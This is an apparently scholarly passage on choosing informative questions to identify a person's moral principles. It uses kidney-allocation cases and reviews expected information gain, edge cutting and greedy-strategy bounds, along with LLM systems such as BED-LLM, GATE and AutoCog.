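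*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing the questions that a language model asks, and gives an example from a game in which the model has to guess a famous person. If the model asks whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal, its uncertainty about the answer is 0.89 bits. But the uncertainty would still be 0.88 bits if the model knew who the person was, so the expected gain is only 0.01 bits. Asking whether the person is European has an expected gain of 0.80 bits, because knowing who the person was would reduce the uncertainty from 0.97 bits to 0.17. The figures are illustrative, but they show that two questions can differ widely in expected gain even when their answers are about equally hard to predict.

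Votes have a similar problem when principles predict answers with different degrees of confidence. Suppose one principle gives answer A a probability of 52% and another gives it 48%. A vote counts this as an even split, which gets the best possible score. But the two predictions are nearly the same, so the expected information gain is only about 0.001 bits.

If the flip rate is the same for every case, though, the shortcut does no harm, because the second term of BALD is a constant (0.47 bits in the kidney example) and subtracting it doesn't change the ranking. Uncertainty sampling, a vote weighted by probability and expected information gain will all select the case with the most even split. They can select different cases only when some answers are noisier than others, as they probably are when a person finds the options almost equally good. It is then important to adjust the scores for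 how stable each answer will be.

The experimental results fit this explanation. Houlsby and colleagues compared BALD with eight other ways of choosing questions, including random choice, on artificial and real datasets. On an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between the two classes, uncertainty sampling and committee votes both did badly. On many of the real datasets, uncertainty sampling did as well as BALD, and the researchers took this as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. BALD was the best method overall, although it sometimes chose poor questions at the start, when it had little data.

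Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, found a larger effect in a simulation of people choosing between lotteries, where the program had to work out which of four economic theories had produced the choices. Uncertainty sampling did significantly worse than asking random questions, and so did choosing questions by how much of the version space they were expected to eliminate. Expected information gain did significantly better than random. The simulated choices were least predictable when the two lotteries were almost equally attractive, so uncertainty sampling could waste many questions on near-ties.

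### Principles with adjustable numbers

The scores so far depend on a fixed threshold in Exception and a fixed *w* in Score. If these numbers are unknown, each principle becomes a family of rules, and a verdict that contradicts one rule may still fit others in its family.

Statisticians have faced this problem in chemistry and engineering since the 1960s. Two models of a reaction can both fit the existing measurements because the experimenter can adjust the constants in each. *Designs for Discriminating Between Two Rival Models* (Hunter and Reiner, 1965) proposed fitting both models to the data so far and running the next experiment where their predictions are furthest apart. The score of an experiment is (*y*<sub>1</sub> − *y*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>, where *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> are the two models' predictions for it.

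This score doesn't account for how reliable the predictions are. Suppose two models predict 10 and 14 under one set of conditions, each with a standard deviation of 10, and 10 and 12 under another, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Hunter and Reiner's score favours the first experiment, 16 to 4, even though a difference of 4 is small relative to a standard deviation of 10. The score in *Discrimination Among Mechanistic Models* (Box and Hill, 1967) accounts for this uncertainty. When the predictions are equally uncertain, it is proportional to the squared difference divided by the variance, which is 0.16 for the first experiment and 16 for the second. It also multiplies by the models' current probabilities, so it can be used with more than two models. The score is an upper bound on the expected information gain about which model is right.

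*The Design of Experiments for Discriminating Between Two Rival Models* (Atkinson and Fedorov, 1975) uses a different criterion, T-optimality. The experimenter assumes that one model is true, adjusts the rival's constants to fit the first model's predictions as closely as possible, and chooses the experiments for which even this best fit is poor.

In the kidney example, suppose the person holds Exception and the rival is the whole family of rules "gain plus *w* times the wait". Exception implies A in Case 2, which counts against Score with *w* = 2. But a rule with *w* = 1 also implies A, by 17 to 16, so no answer to Case 2 alone can refute the family. Cases 1 and 2 together can, because the answer B to Case 1 requires *w* to be above 1.67 and the answer A to Case 2 requires it to be below 1.25.

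The experiments that T-optimality picks depend on which model one assumes to be true, but the experiments are meant to find that out. If the person really holds Score with *w* = 2, they will answer B to both Cases 1 and 2. An exception with a threshold of 4 years fits both answers, so this pair no longer separates the families. Cases 2 and 3 are safer because they refute the wrong family whichever of the two principles the person holds.

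In cognitive science, Jay Myung, Daniel Cavagnaro and Mark Pitt developed a Bayesian version called adaptive design optimization. After each response, a program updates the probabilities of the models and their constants, then selects the stimulus expected to reveal most about which model is right. One use is to choose how long to wait before testing someone's memory, to find out whether forgetting follows a power law or an exponential curve.

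Golovin and colleagues did something similar with 11 people, each of whom made 30 choices between two lotteries with payoffs of −10, 0 or 10 dollars. A program used each person's earlier answers to pick the next pair, and each person received a payment based on one of their choices. Seven people's choices best fitted the theory that people maximise the average payoff, two people's best fitted prospect theory, which gives losses more weight than gains, and the other two theories each best fitted one person's. The experiment shows that the loop can run in real time with real people, but not that the classifications are right, since nobody knows which theory, if any, each person was following.

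### Which principle, or which number?

When principles have adjustable numbers, an answer can provide information about which family is right, about the numbers within a family, or about both. Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, use a score that splits exactly into these two parts:

information about family and numbers = information about the family + information about the numbers, given the family.

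The second part is an average over the families, in proportion to their probabilities.

The two parts can favour different cases. Suppose the Exception and Score families each have a probability of 50%. In the Exception family, the threshold is either 4 or 6 years, and in the Score family, *w* is either 1 or 3. The two values in each family are equally likely. For simplicity, the person never slips. The last three columns are in bits.

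| | Exception, 4 years | Exception, 6 years | Score, *w* = 1 | Score, *w* = 3 | About the family | About the number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | B | B | A | B | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Case 2 | B | A | A | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Case 3 | B | B | A | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Case 3 shows which family is right but reveals nothing about the numbers. Case 2 gives information only about the numbers, because half of the rules in each family imply B, making that answer equally likely whichever family the person's rule belongs to. In the original list, Case 2 separated Exception from Score perfectly only because the list had fixed the threshold at 5 and *w* at 2.

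The total is the same for Cases 2 and 3, so which to ask first depends on the purpose. A philosopher who wants to know whether waiting time works as an exception or as one factor among others should ask about Case 3, and can treat the numbers as what statisticians call nuisance parameters. Houlsby and colleagues give a version of BALD that averages over such parameters, leaving only the information about the family. A hospital that wants to predict the person's verdicts on future patients needs to learn the numbers too. Yuh and colleagues choose experiments by the total, which led to a lower final prediction error in their simulated scientific tasks than using either part alone.

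The starting weights also matter. In the example, each family gets half of the weight, divided among its members. If every rule had the same weight instead, the result would depend on how many rules each family was divided into. With 19 thresholds for Exception and one value of *w* for Score, Exception would start with 95% of the weight before any answer had supported it. Yuh and colleagues avoid this by giving each family the same starting weight, whatever its form.

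### Differences that do not matter

Expected information gain treats every bit as equally useful. That suits Lindley's purpose of gaining knowledge rather than reaching a decision, but it can lead to questions about distinctions with no practical consequences.

Freund and colleagues give an example in which this score fails badly. A concept has two unknown thresholds, one for each of two kinds of input. In kidney terms, suppose a person uses one exchange rate between life-years and waiting time for adults and another for children. A well-chosen question about either rate yields 1 bit, so the score does not favor alternating between them. A program that happens to ask only about adults could gain 10 bits from ten questions and narrow the adult rate to about a thousandth of its original range, but it would predict verdicts about children no better than when it started. Query by committee avoids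 this problem if it draws its cases from the patients who turn up. Once the adult rate is nearly settled, two rules that fit the verdicts so far will rarely disagree about adults, so most of the questions will be about children.

Another remedy is to score a question by how much its answer would reveal about the verdicts on particular future cases. Yuh and colleagues also try one such score, expected predictive information gain. If a waiting list had only adults, learning the rate for children would add nothing to a question's score.

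One can also group the principles by the decisions they lead to, as Golovin and colleagues do in a method called *equivalence class edge cutting*. The method draws a line between every two principles that lead to different decisions, and weights the line by the product of their probabilities. An answer cuts a line if it rules out at least one of the two principles, and a question's score is the expected total weight of the lines its answer cuts.

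Suppose a hospital has to choose between two computer systems, one that ranks patients by gain alone and one that also records waiting times. The first is enough if the person holds Gain, but the hospital needs the second if the person holds Wait, Exception or Score. Three lines connect Gain to the other principles, each with a weight of 0.25 × 0.25 = 1/16. If the person never slips, either answer to Case 1 cuts all three lines, since A rules out everything but Gain and B rules out Gain. In Case 2, B also cuts all three, but A leaves the line between Gain and Exception. The two answers are equally likely, so Case 2 cuts 2.5 lines on average. Case 1 therefore scores 3/16 and Case 2 scores 2.5/16, even though Case 2 provides more information about the principles (1 bit, compared with 0.81). The hospital should ask about Case 1, and will not need a second question.

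With longer lists, ignoring the decisions can waste many more questions. Golovin and colleagues describe a problem with 100 equally likely hypotheses, 99 of which lead to one decision and the last to another. Each question tests a single hypothesis, so asking about the last one settles the decision. But every question eliminates the same expected share of the hypotheses, so a program that chooses questions only by this share may ask about 50 on average before it reaches the right one.

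Calculating the expected information gain about the decision, instead of about the principle, would also select Case 1 in the hospital example. But a score that considers only the next question can miss questions that reveal little on their own but much in combination. For example, suppose the only aim is to find out which of the two families is right. Case 2 alone provides no information about this, but it makes Case 1 more useful. If the answer to Case 2 is A, only Exception with 6 years and Score with *w* = 1 remain, and Case 1 separates them. If the answer is B, Case 1 separates nothing. On average, asking Case 2 first increases the information Case 1 is expected to provide about the family from 0.31 to 0.5 bits.

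Edge cutting gives Case 2 credit for this. Four lines connect the two Exception rules to the two Score rules, and Case 2 cuts three of them whichever answer the person gives. Case 1 cuts 2.5 on average, and Case 3 cuts all four. Golovin and colleagues show that choosing questions by their expected information about the decision can take far more questions than necessary in some problems, and they prove a limit on how much worse edge cutting can do than the best possible sequence of questions.

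Noise complicates the method, because an answer that might be a slip doesn't rule anything out. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) states that some lines may therefore remain even after every available test. Golovin and colleagues aim only to reach the decision one would have made after running all the tests. They also use a faster approximation, which adds up the squares of the weights and selects the question expected to increase this sum the most. The sum is 0.25 for four equal weights and 1 when one principle is certain. If each principle leads to its own decision, Case 2 raises the sum to 0.41 and Case 1 raises it to 0.39 at a flip rate of 10%. In the lottery simulation, this approximation beat expected information gain when the constants were fixed, but expected information gain did slightly better when the constants were uncertain too.

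All decision-focused scores require someone to say in advance which decisions are at stake. The hospital could stop after one question because it was only choosing a computer system. If it then has to write the formula that ranks patients, it will need to know whether the person holds Wait, Exception or Score. An answer of B to Case 1 is not enough for that, because it fits all three.

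## Finding or writing the discriminating case

The cases to be scored and ranked can come from a fixed pool, from combinations of coded features, or from a language model that writes them as free text. The source matters because the loop can't separate two principles if both imply the same verdict on every available case.

### Pools, features and free text

A fixed pool is a collection of cases that existed before the loop began, such as records of past transplant decisions. Its cases are realistic, and a program can work out every principle's verdict on every case in advance. But the pool may not contain the case one needs. Suppose patients' gains are spread evenly over 20 life-years and their waiting times are spread evenly and independently over 10 years. Then one in eight random pairs of patients separates Gain from Exception, so a pool of 20 pairs has a 93% chance of containing at least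 one such pair. For a finer distinction, such as between an exception that starts at 5 years and one that starts at 6, only 4.5% of pairs separate the two, and the chance falls to 60%.

When features are coded, a program can build a discriminating case. It can separate those two thresholds with a pair in which the patient with the smaller gain has waited five and a half years longer. If gains run from 1 to 25 and waits from 0 to 10, both in whole years, there are 275 possible patients and 37,675 possible pairs, and a program can score them all. With ten attributes of five levels each, there are about 48 trillion pairs, so the program has to score a sample or search for good ones. Some combinations also don't fit any real patient, such as an 80-year-old who would gain 25 years of life.

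More basically, a program can't combine features that nobody coded. If the hospital had promised the kidney to one of the patients, no combination of gain and waiting time could express that. In GenEth, the ethicist had to notice that a feature was missing and add it. A language model can write a case about a broken promise, or about a patient who caused their own illness, without anyone planning for it. But the principles' verdicts then no longer follow by arithmetic, so an executor has to work them out from the text. The text will also contain details that nobody meant to test.

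### Asking a language model for an edge case

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of a language model writing the questions. They called the approach generative active task elicitation (GATE) and tried three versions with GPT-4. One wrote edge cases for the person to judge, another asked yes-or-no questions, which could be more general, and the third asked open-ended questions. In each version, they showed GPT-4 the conversation so far and instructed it to ask whatever would reveal the most beyond what it had already covered.

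The moral task was to find out when, if ever, a person thinks it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. An edge case might describe a thief who can't find work and a large corporation that would not notice the loss. A yes-or-no question might be whether stealing is ethical to feed a starving child, and an open-ended one might ask how hunger or poverty affects the ethics of stealing. Of the study's 388 participants, 121 did this task. About 30 answered each type of question for five minutes, and another 30 wrote a paragraph about their views instead. Everyone then judged test scenarios the researchers had written by hand. GPT-4 used each transcript or paragraph to estimate the probability that the person would answer yes to each scenario. The main measure was how far and how quickly GPT-4's probability for the person's real answers rose above its estimate with no information.

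All three types of question significantly improved predictions of people's moral answers compared with asking nothing. Yes-or-no questions also did better than the written paragraphs in every domain of the study, but in the moral task no question type had a statistically significant advantage over the paragraphs. With about 30 people per method, the experiment can't establish that generated edge cases are better than general questions or than asking people to explain themselves.

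It also can't compare generated moral cases with cases from a pool, because there was no pool of bread-stealing cases. Li and colleagues compared generated questions with a pool of 160,000 news articles on a different task, predicting which articles a person would like to read. Questions written by GPT-4, especially open-ended ones, led to significantly better predictions than asking people to label articles from the pool, whether the program drew the articles at random or chose them to cover a range of topics.

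One result favours showing people cases over relying on their own statement of a principle. In the moral task, people who wrote a paragraph gave it an average of 5.4 out of 7 for how well it covered their preferences, and 4.8 after they had seen the test scenarios.

GPT-4 had no list of rival principles in this study and no score for its questions, so it could produce an unusual case that did not separate any two principles the person might plausibly hold. Li and colleagues suggest adding an explicit measure of uncertainty or disagreement. Their transcripts also show a problem with free text. GPT-4 asked one participant whether it is ethical to steal bread if you can afford it but the store is closed. The participant said no, because of the damage to the store. The question had not mentioned damage, so the participant presumably imagined a break-in, and the answer may reflect a view about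 breaking in more than about theft.

### Checking that a written case works

Suppose the loop needs a case that separates Exception from Score. The first step is to give a language model both principles in full and ask it to describe two patients about whom they disagree. It might return this:

*Maria, a 34-year-old mother of two, would gain 22 life-years and has waited 2 years. David, a 61-year-old retired bus driver, would gain 12 life-years and has waited 8 years.*

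This case looks right, because Maria is ahead on gain and David on waiting time. The next step is to apply each principle separately. Exception gives the kidney to David, who has waited 6 years longer. Score also gives it to David, by 28 to 26, so the case doesn't discriminate between the principles. Reducing David's gain to 8 life-years fixes the problem, because Score then favours Maria by 26 to 24 while Exception still favours David.

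The requests should be separate because Liao and colleagues found that judge models often change their verdict on a rule when it appears alongside others. The executor also shouldn't be told that the principles are supposed to disagree, since that could lead it to report a disagreement that isn't there.

The next step is to control for irrelevant details. If the person chooses Maria, the loop will count the verdict as support for Score, but the person may have chosen her because she has children. Deleting the children may not be enough, because readers fill in what a case leaves out. A patient who would gain 22 years sounds young, and someone who favours younger patients would choose her for that reason. It is safer to state that both patients are 50, that neither has dependants, and that David would gain less because of another medical condition. Another option is to ask about two versions,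 one in which Maria has the children and one in which David does. This requires an extra question, but if the person chooses whichever patient has the children, the candidate set is missing a principle that takes them into account.

The last check is to reword the case and run the executor again. One can reverse the order of the patients, change their names, or replace "has waited 8 years" with "joined the list in 2018". None of this should change what a principle implies. If rewording changes the verdict of an arithmetical rule like Score, the executor has made a mistake. If it changes the verdict of a rule containing a phrase like "much longer", the rule may be too vague for this case.

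Even occasional errors in the executor's predictions make a case much less informative. At a flip rate of 10%, an executor that gets one prediction in ten wrong reduces the information from an evenly split case from 0.53 bits to 0.32. The person would then have to answer five questions to provide about as much information as three would with error-free predictions.

### Building dilemmas from a causal template

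Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, control the details with a template. A researcher draws a causal diagram of a dilemma in which an action leads to both good and harm. A language model then fills in the parts (who the agent is, what they can do, what good and harm would follow, what else could cause the harm), and a program joins the parts into stories. The diagram has three switches, shown here for a story about Noor, an architect who could renovate a city park.

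| What varies | One setting | The other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the harm | Depriving residents of the park is a means to improving it | It is a side effect of improving it |
| Whether Noor can avoid the harm | Without the renovation, residents keep the park | The city has ordered construction anyway |
| What Noor does | She renovates the park | She does not stop a colleague from renovating it |

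Three switches give eight versions of each story. Fränken and colleagues produced 50 stories in this way, and so 400 items.

The switches correspond to distinctions that moral principles draw. A principle that considers only outcomes implies the same verdict whether the harm is a means or a side effect, while a principle against using harm as a means does not. If a person objects to one version and accepts the other, that counts against the outcome principle whatever the person thinks about parks, because both versions have the same park, residents and architect. The comparison holds these irrelevant details constant, since they can't all be removed from a single case.

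GPT-4 did not reliably distinguish means from side effects when it had to write both causal structures in one response, so the researchers generated the two in separate requests and supervised that stage. They then had GPT-4 add the other switches to the supervised stories.

The finished stories still need the checks from the Maria and David example. In the "means" version, the renovation "requires temporarily depriving the community of a beloved recreational space". But the building work is what improves the park's facilities, and the closure is a side effect of that work. An executor with a principle against using harm as a means could reasonably conclude that the principle doesn't forbid this renovation. The label from the diagram would then not match the story.

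Fränken and colleagues also ran a pretest in which 80 people rated the good and bad outcomes of ten stories on a seven-point scale. They rated severe harms 1.42 points worse than mild ones, as intended. They rated the outcomes about the same in the means and side-effect versions; otherwise, a difference in verdicts could simply reflect a worse harm. The main experiment used only the mild stories because earlier work had found that severe harm can mask the effects of other factors.

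In the main experiment, 100 other people rated how permissibly Noor and the agents in the other stories behaved. They rated harm as a means 0.09 points lower than harm as a side effect, and avoidable harm 0.24 points lower than unavoidable harm. Both differences are in the predicted direction but small. Switching between acting and not acting did not have the predicted effect. If anything, people rated failing to prevent harm as slightly less permissible than causing it.

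The researchers suggest that this is partly due to the stories. The template turns an action into an omission by adding a colleague who does the renovating, which changes who causes the harm as well as whether Noor acts. Readers may also assume that someone else would renovate the park if Noor did not, which would make the "avoidable" harm unavoidable. A weak effect could therefore mean that people care little about the distinction, or that the two versions did not differ as intended. Asking people after each case what they thought would have happened otherwise would help distinguish these explanations.

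### Choosing among the model's questions

A language model can write many cases or questions at once, and BED-LLM, a method by Choudhury and colleagues, uses the information-gain formula to choose among them. In each round, the language model lists hypotheses about the answer. The program discards any hypothesis that conflicts with an earlier reply and gives the rest equal weight. The model then proposes a set of questions and gives the probability of each possible reply to each question under each hypothesis. The program uses these probabilities to calculate which question has the highest expected information gain.

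The researchers tested the method on the game of 20 Questions, with 100 things to guess in each of three categories. They compared it with several simpler methods. In one, the language model just asks its next question. In another, it sees a set of candidate questions produced as in BED-LLM and picks the one it judges most informative. A third method picks the question that splits the hypotheses most evenly. These are the success rates when GPT-4o asked the questions:

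| | Model just asks | Model picks from candidates | Most even split | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 45% | 70% | 83% | 93% |
| Celebrities | 45% | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Things | 34% | 42% | 40% | 64% |

The most relevant comparison here is between the second and last columns, which shows that GPT-4o could write informative questions but was much worse at recognising them, even though the calculation that did recognise them used GPT-4o's own probabilities. Discarding the refuted hypotheses was just as important. When the researchers skipped that step and relied on the model to account for earlier replies, the success rate fell to 25% for animals, 52% for celebrities and 19% for things. In two of the three categories, that is worse than when the model simply asked its own questions.

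Moral principles are harder to tell apart than animals, because two principles may differ only in an exception that rarely applies, while "Is it a mammal?" has a clear answer for nearly every animal. In a second experiment, which is closer to that situation, the program had five multiple-choice questions to work out a person's taste in films from a space of possible written profiles. BED-LLM improved the resulting recommendations, though by less than in the first experiment. Choudhury and colleagues also found that asking the model for questions that divide its hypotheses into equal groups works well when the hypotheses are distinct items, but less well when they are complex and overlap. In both experiments, the person was played by another language model that had been told the right answer or profile.

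### Systems that propose theories and test them on people

In 2026, two research groups went further and had language models propose theories of human judgement, design experiments to distinguish between those theories, and recruit people to take part. Neither system deals with morality, but each runs the whole cycle of proposing and testing theories.

*AUTO-PSYCH* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studies which of two sequences of coin flips people judge more random. Its system starts with four theories from the psychological literature, each written as a program that predicts choices. One agent, a language model with access to computing tools, proposes 100 to 300 pairs of sequences. The system selects the pairs with the highest expected information gain, posts an experiment online and collects the answers. Other agents then look for patterns that the best theory fails to reproduce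 and write new theories to explain them.

The researchers first tested the system on artificial data, for which they knew the right theory. They generated the answers from either one of the four starting theories, which they hid from the system, or an invented theory that no psychologist would propose, such as that sequences with more heads look more random. The system's final theory was consistently closer to the right one than any theory it had started with.

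They then ran the system three times, each time with three experiments of 40 participants. Every run produced a theory that fitted the answers better than the original four, though in one run the improvement was slight. Two of the runs produced theories in which people compare a sequence with a mental prototype of randomness, and the other produced one in which people estimate how likely it is that a fair coin made the sequence. These different theories predict much the same choices. The typical difference between any two was at most 9 percentage points, whereas each missed people's actual choice rates by 13 to 15 points (some of which is noise). So even though the system chose its questions to separate theories, the choice among the theories it wrote was still underdetermined.

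Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, present a similar system called AutoCog. Participants choose the better of two products after seeing ratings of each from several experts whose reliability they know. The established theories of such choices resemble ways of combining moral considerations. People might follow the most reliable expert who rates the products differently, count the experts who favor each product, or add up the ratings weighted by reliability, as Score does with gain and waiting time.

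AutoCog keeps two theories at a time, each with a language-model agent as its advocate. Each agent proposes an experiment in which its own theory should do better and a statistic that would show it. Before anyone takes part, the system simulates the experiment many times under both theories. It accepts the design only if the statistic would clearly distinguish the theories with 25 participants. This is the same check as applying Exception and Score separately to Maria and David, except that it also allows for noise in the answers and unknown numbers in the theories. If no design passes after a limited number of attempts, the system runs the last one anyway.

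In tests on simulated choices, AutoCog usually recovered the strategy behind the data when that strategy was not one of its two starting theories. The average squared error was 0.066 for the starting theories and 0.013 for the final ones. The final theories' error rose to 0.029 when the researchers replaced three quarters of the simulated answers with coin tosses. AutoCog also recovered some strange strategies, such as alternating between the two products, but needed more rounds to approximate others, such as choosing against the majority of experts.

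One run with people, which used ten experiments and 250 participants, began with two of the three established theories and ended with a theory that includes all three. This theory raises each expert's reliability to a power before adding up the weighted ratings. A power of 0 amounts to counting experts, a power of 1 gives the ordinary weighted sum, and a very high power lets the most reliable expert decide. Researchers could then ask which power each person uses instead of which principle people follow. On data from an earlier study by other researchers, the new theory predicted choices better than any of the three it replaced.

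A second run used a longer rating scale and produced a theory of diminishing returns, in which an extra point counts for more when a rating is low. The researchers preregistered the theory's predictions and tested them on new participants. In one case, people chose between products rated (1, 4, 2, 2) and (0, 5, 2, 2). Each product is one point ahead on one rating, but the first product's advantage is at the low end of the scale. In cases like this, people chose the product with the low-end advantage 58% of the time, significantly more than half. The theory also predicted that adding the same number of points to every rating would weaken people's preferences. This effect was only 2.9 percentage points. It passed the planned one-sided test, but its 95% interval just includes zero.

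The same idea gives a new kind of kidney case. Suppose we ask a person to choose between (10, 2) and (5, 4), and then between (25, 2) and (20, 4). Any rule of the form "gain plus *w* times the wait" must give the same answer both times, because the patients differ by 5 in gain and 2 in waiting time in each case. But someone who values each extra life-year less than the last might give the kidney to the first patient in one case and the second patient in the other. The rule "the square root of the gain, plus 0.35 for each year waited" does this. One pair of cases can therefore count against weighted sums with any value of *w*.

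### Keeping the scoring outside the language model

In AutoCog, a language model interprets the results and decides which theory to revise. Other systems use the language model only to propose theories. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes one that looks for scientific laws, such as the equation for the rate of a chemical reaction. The language model proposes equations, and ordinary statistical software fits them to the data, calculates how probable each one is and picks the next experiment. To address misspecification, the software prompts the language model for new equations when even the best one predicts badly.

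This division of labour can still lead to the wrong law. After 15 experiments, the system had found the exact form of one reaction law. For another, it had found the true law multiplied by unnecessary factors. For a third, it had the wrong form, and its prediction error was 0.115, compared with 0.018 for a rival system. Murphy evaluates the system by how well it predicts new experiments, not by whether it finds the true mechanism, because different mechanisms can lead to similar predictions.

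Bayesian Model Discovery, the system by Yuh and colleagues, divides the work in the same way. Its software also gives the language model information about where each equation's predictions went wrong. For example, a curved pattern of errors around a straight line can suggest a curved equation. On four sets of simulated scientific problems, the system had a lower final error than language models that chose experiments and made predictions directly, and than several other automated systems.

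Some evidence points the other way. One of the four sets, BoxingGym, is a collection of simulated experiments in fields from ecology to psychology. Yuh and colleagues acknowledge that its developers had found no consistent benefit from giving a language model a statistical model to work with. But their own system did best on BoxingGym too, possibly because its software makes the predictions and chooses the experiments itself, so the language model can't override the statistical results.

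For moral principles, this suggests using a language model to write the principles and cases, and an ordinary program to store the weights, calculate the scores and choose the question. The separation can't be complete, because something still has to apply principles written in words to the cases. AutoCog has a related gap, even though its theories are programs. It checks that a program runs and predicts the data, but not that the program does what its description says.

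### Moral judgement has no answer key

The tests on artificial data work because the researchers know which theory produced the answers and can count how often the system finds it. No one else knows what principle produces a person's moral judgements, and the person may not know either. Researchers can still test a loop for moral principles on artificial data by having a program answer according to Exception and checking whether the loop returns Exception. This can reveal errors in the scoring or a list of cases that is too narrow, but not whether real people judge by anything like the listed principles.

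Using a language model as the participant doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 answer questions as various people, including followers of Kantian ethics, utilitarianism and ethical egoism. The methods that worked best on simulated people also tended to work best on real ones for article recommendations and a task about email addresses, but not for the moral task. The researchers suggest that a one-line description of someone's ethics may leave out too much of how people reason. BED-LLM's results, which come entirely from simulated answerers, may therefore not carry over to moral questions.

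Another difference is that the two psychological systems mostly fit their theories to the combined answers of many people. If half of a group follows Gain and half follows Wait, a theory fitted to the whole group could look like a noisy version of Score, which nobody in the group holds. The loop for moral principles has to fit one person's answers at a time, or at least allow different people to hold different principles. That leaves it with far fewer answers, because each AutoCog participant made about 96 quick choices and few people would read 96 moral dilemmas with care.

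Yuh and colleagues also hid the names of the variables and the description of the task on three of their four sets of problems, so that the language model could not just recall a known law. This precaution only partly carries over to ethics. One could hide the labels on two columns of numbers for gain and waiting time, but in a dilemma that involves a promise or a betrayal, hiding the meaning of the words also removes the moral problem. A language model that writes principles for such dilemmas will tend towards those that are common in its training data. Prystawski and colleagues raise this as a general concern about automated science, since theories that AI agents are unlikely to propose might never be tested. Philosophers and participants can add principles that the model would not have proposed.

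The follow-up experiment carries over most directly. After the loop has settled on a principle, one can write ten new cases, record what the principle implies for each, and only then ask the person for verdicts. If the loop settles on Score but Score matches only six of the ten new verdicts, the result is in doubt, because someone who holds Score and errs 10% of the time would match six or fewer only about once in 80 attempts.

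## How many questions it takes

Two yes-or-no questions can separate the four kidney principles. With *k* questions there are 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible patterns of answers, and each principle needs its own pattern, so separating *N* principles takes at least log<sub>2</sub> *N* questions. For a thousand principles the minimum is 10, because nine questions allow only 512 patterns and ten allow 1,024. By the same count, MedEthEx's four training cases could separate at most 16 principles.

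Asking a question that might identify a principle immediately doesn't bring the average number of questions below this minimum. Starting with Case 1 may identify Gain after one question, but if the four principles are equally likely, it takes 2.25 questions on average, compared with exactly 2 for Cases 2 and 3. Allowing more possible answers to each question does lower the minimum. If the person can also say that the patients have equal claims, seven questions have 2,187 possible patterns of answers, which could be enough to distinguish a thousand principles.

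The minimum can be reached only if every question splits the surviving principles about evenly. For the rules "gain plus *w* times the wait", a program can always build a case that tests whether *w* is above or below the middle of its remaining range. If *w* is between 0 and 10, halving the range ten times leaves a width of 10/1,024, or about a hundredth of a life-year.

### When no question splits the list evenly

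Suppose that under each of a thousand principles, the kidney goes to the patient who would gain more from it, with one exception unique to that principle. One principle has an exception for past organ donors, another for people who fell ill through their work. A case about a past donor tests only the first of these. If the person answering makes no exception for the donor, 999 principles remain, and the next case again tests only one. Finding the right principle can take 999 questions, or about 500 on average if all the principles are equally likely.

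A written case can sometimes reduce the number of questions by combining exceptions. With eight principles that each make a different exception, a case could describe a patient to whom four of the exceptions apply. Either answer then eliminates four principles, so three questions are enough instead of seven. But with a thousand principles, the first case would need a patient with 500 special circumstances, which would make it unreadable.

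The problem also affects simple families of rules. In *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, Dasgupta gives an example with rules that add up two weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. For instance, if the hospital has already told patient A to prepare for surgery, a rule might give B the kidney only if B's weighted advantage exceeds some amount. For certain collections of cases, one rule never gives the kidney to B, and for each case another rule gives it to B in that case only. If the person holds the first rule, a program can confirm this only after the person has judged every case in the collection.

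Most rules in this family are easier to find. Dasgupta shows that if all possible patterns of verdicts are equally likely, the average number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases. Other families take many questions even on average. Suppose there are 100 types of case and every principle makes exceptions in exactly two of them. There are 4,950 such principles, so the minimum is 13 questions. But the program has to find both exceptions, which takes about 67 questions on average, in any order. Dasgupta proves that for families in which each principle makes a fixed number of exceptions, the average is at least an eighth of the number of cases.

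These are the numbers of questions needed to find the right principle and be certain of it. A program that starts by guessing "larger gain, no exceptions" may be right immediately, even if it would need hundreds of questions to rule out the alternatives. *The true sample complexity of active learning* makes the related theoretical point that choosing the questions helps in the long run, often enormously, in many problems where researchers believed it did not.

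### How far the even split can fall short

Choosing the question that splits the current weights most evenly is a greedy strategy, because it considers only the next answer. Dasgupta proves a limit on how bad this can be. If the best possible plan takes *Q* questions on average, the greedy strategy takes at most

4*Q* ln(1/*p*),

where *p* is the smallest starting weight of any principle. The result assumes that the person never slips and that the right principle is on the list. With a thousand equally likely principles, ln(1/*p*) is 6.9, so the greedy strategy takes at most about 28 times as many questions as the best plan. That is a loose limit. If the best plan took 10 questions, it would allow 276.

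When the principles have very unequal weights, the greedy strategy can take many more questions than the best plan. Dasgupta describes a family of 41 principles in which the most likely has a weight of one half and the least likely has a weight of about one in two million. The best plan for this family takes fewer than 3 questions on average, while the greedy strategy takes at least 10. The greedy strategy can skip a question that eliminates little but leaves a group of principles that later questions can repeatedly halve.

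Golovin and Krause explain in *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) why the greedy strategy can't fail completely. The average weight that a question eliminates never grows as the version space shrinks. If the best plan is short, some available question must therefore eliminate a good deal right away, and the greedy strategy will choose one that eliminates at least as much. Information gain, however, can sometimes grow as the version space shrinks. In the example with two families of rules, asking about Case 2 first increased the information that Case 1 was expected to give about the family.

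Their limit is looser than Dasgupta's, at (ln(1/*p*) + 1)<sup>2</sup> times what the best plan needs, or about 63 times for a thousand equally likely principles. But it is easier to extend to questions with more than two answers and to questions that take more effort than others, such as long dilemmas that take more time to read. It also covers programs that can't check every possible case. If the program always finds a question at least half as good as the best one, the limit only doubles.

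### What choosing saves

Suppose only two principles are left, and they give different verdicts on 1% of ordinary cases. If questions are chosen at random, about one in a hundred will be such a case, and it takes 299 questions to have a 95% chance of getting at least one. A program that searches for such a case needs one question. The exceptions that start at 5 and 6 years are easier to separate at random, since they give different verdicts on about 4.5% of random pairs, but this still takes about 22 questions on average.

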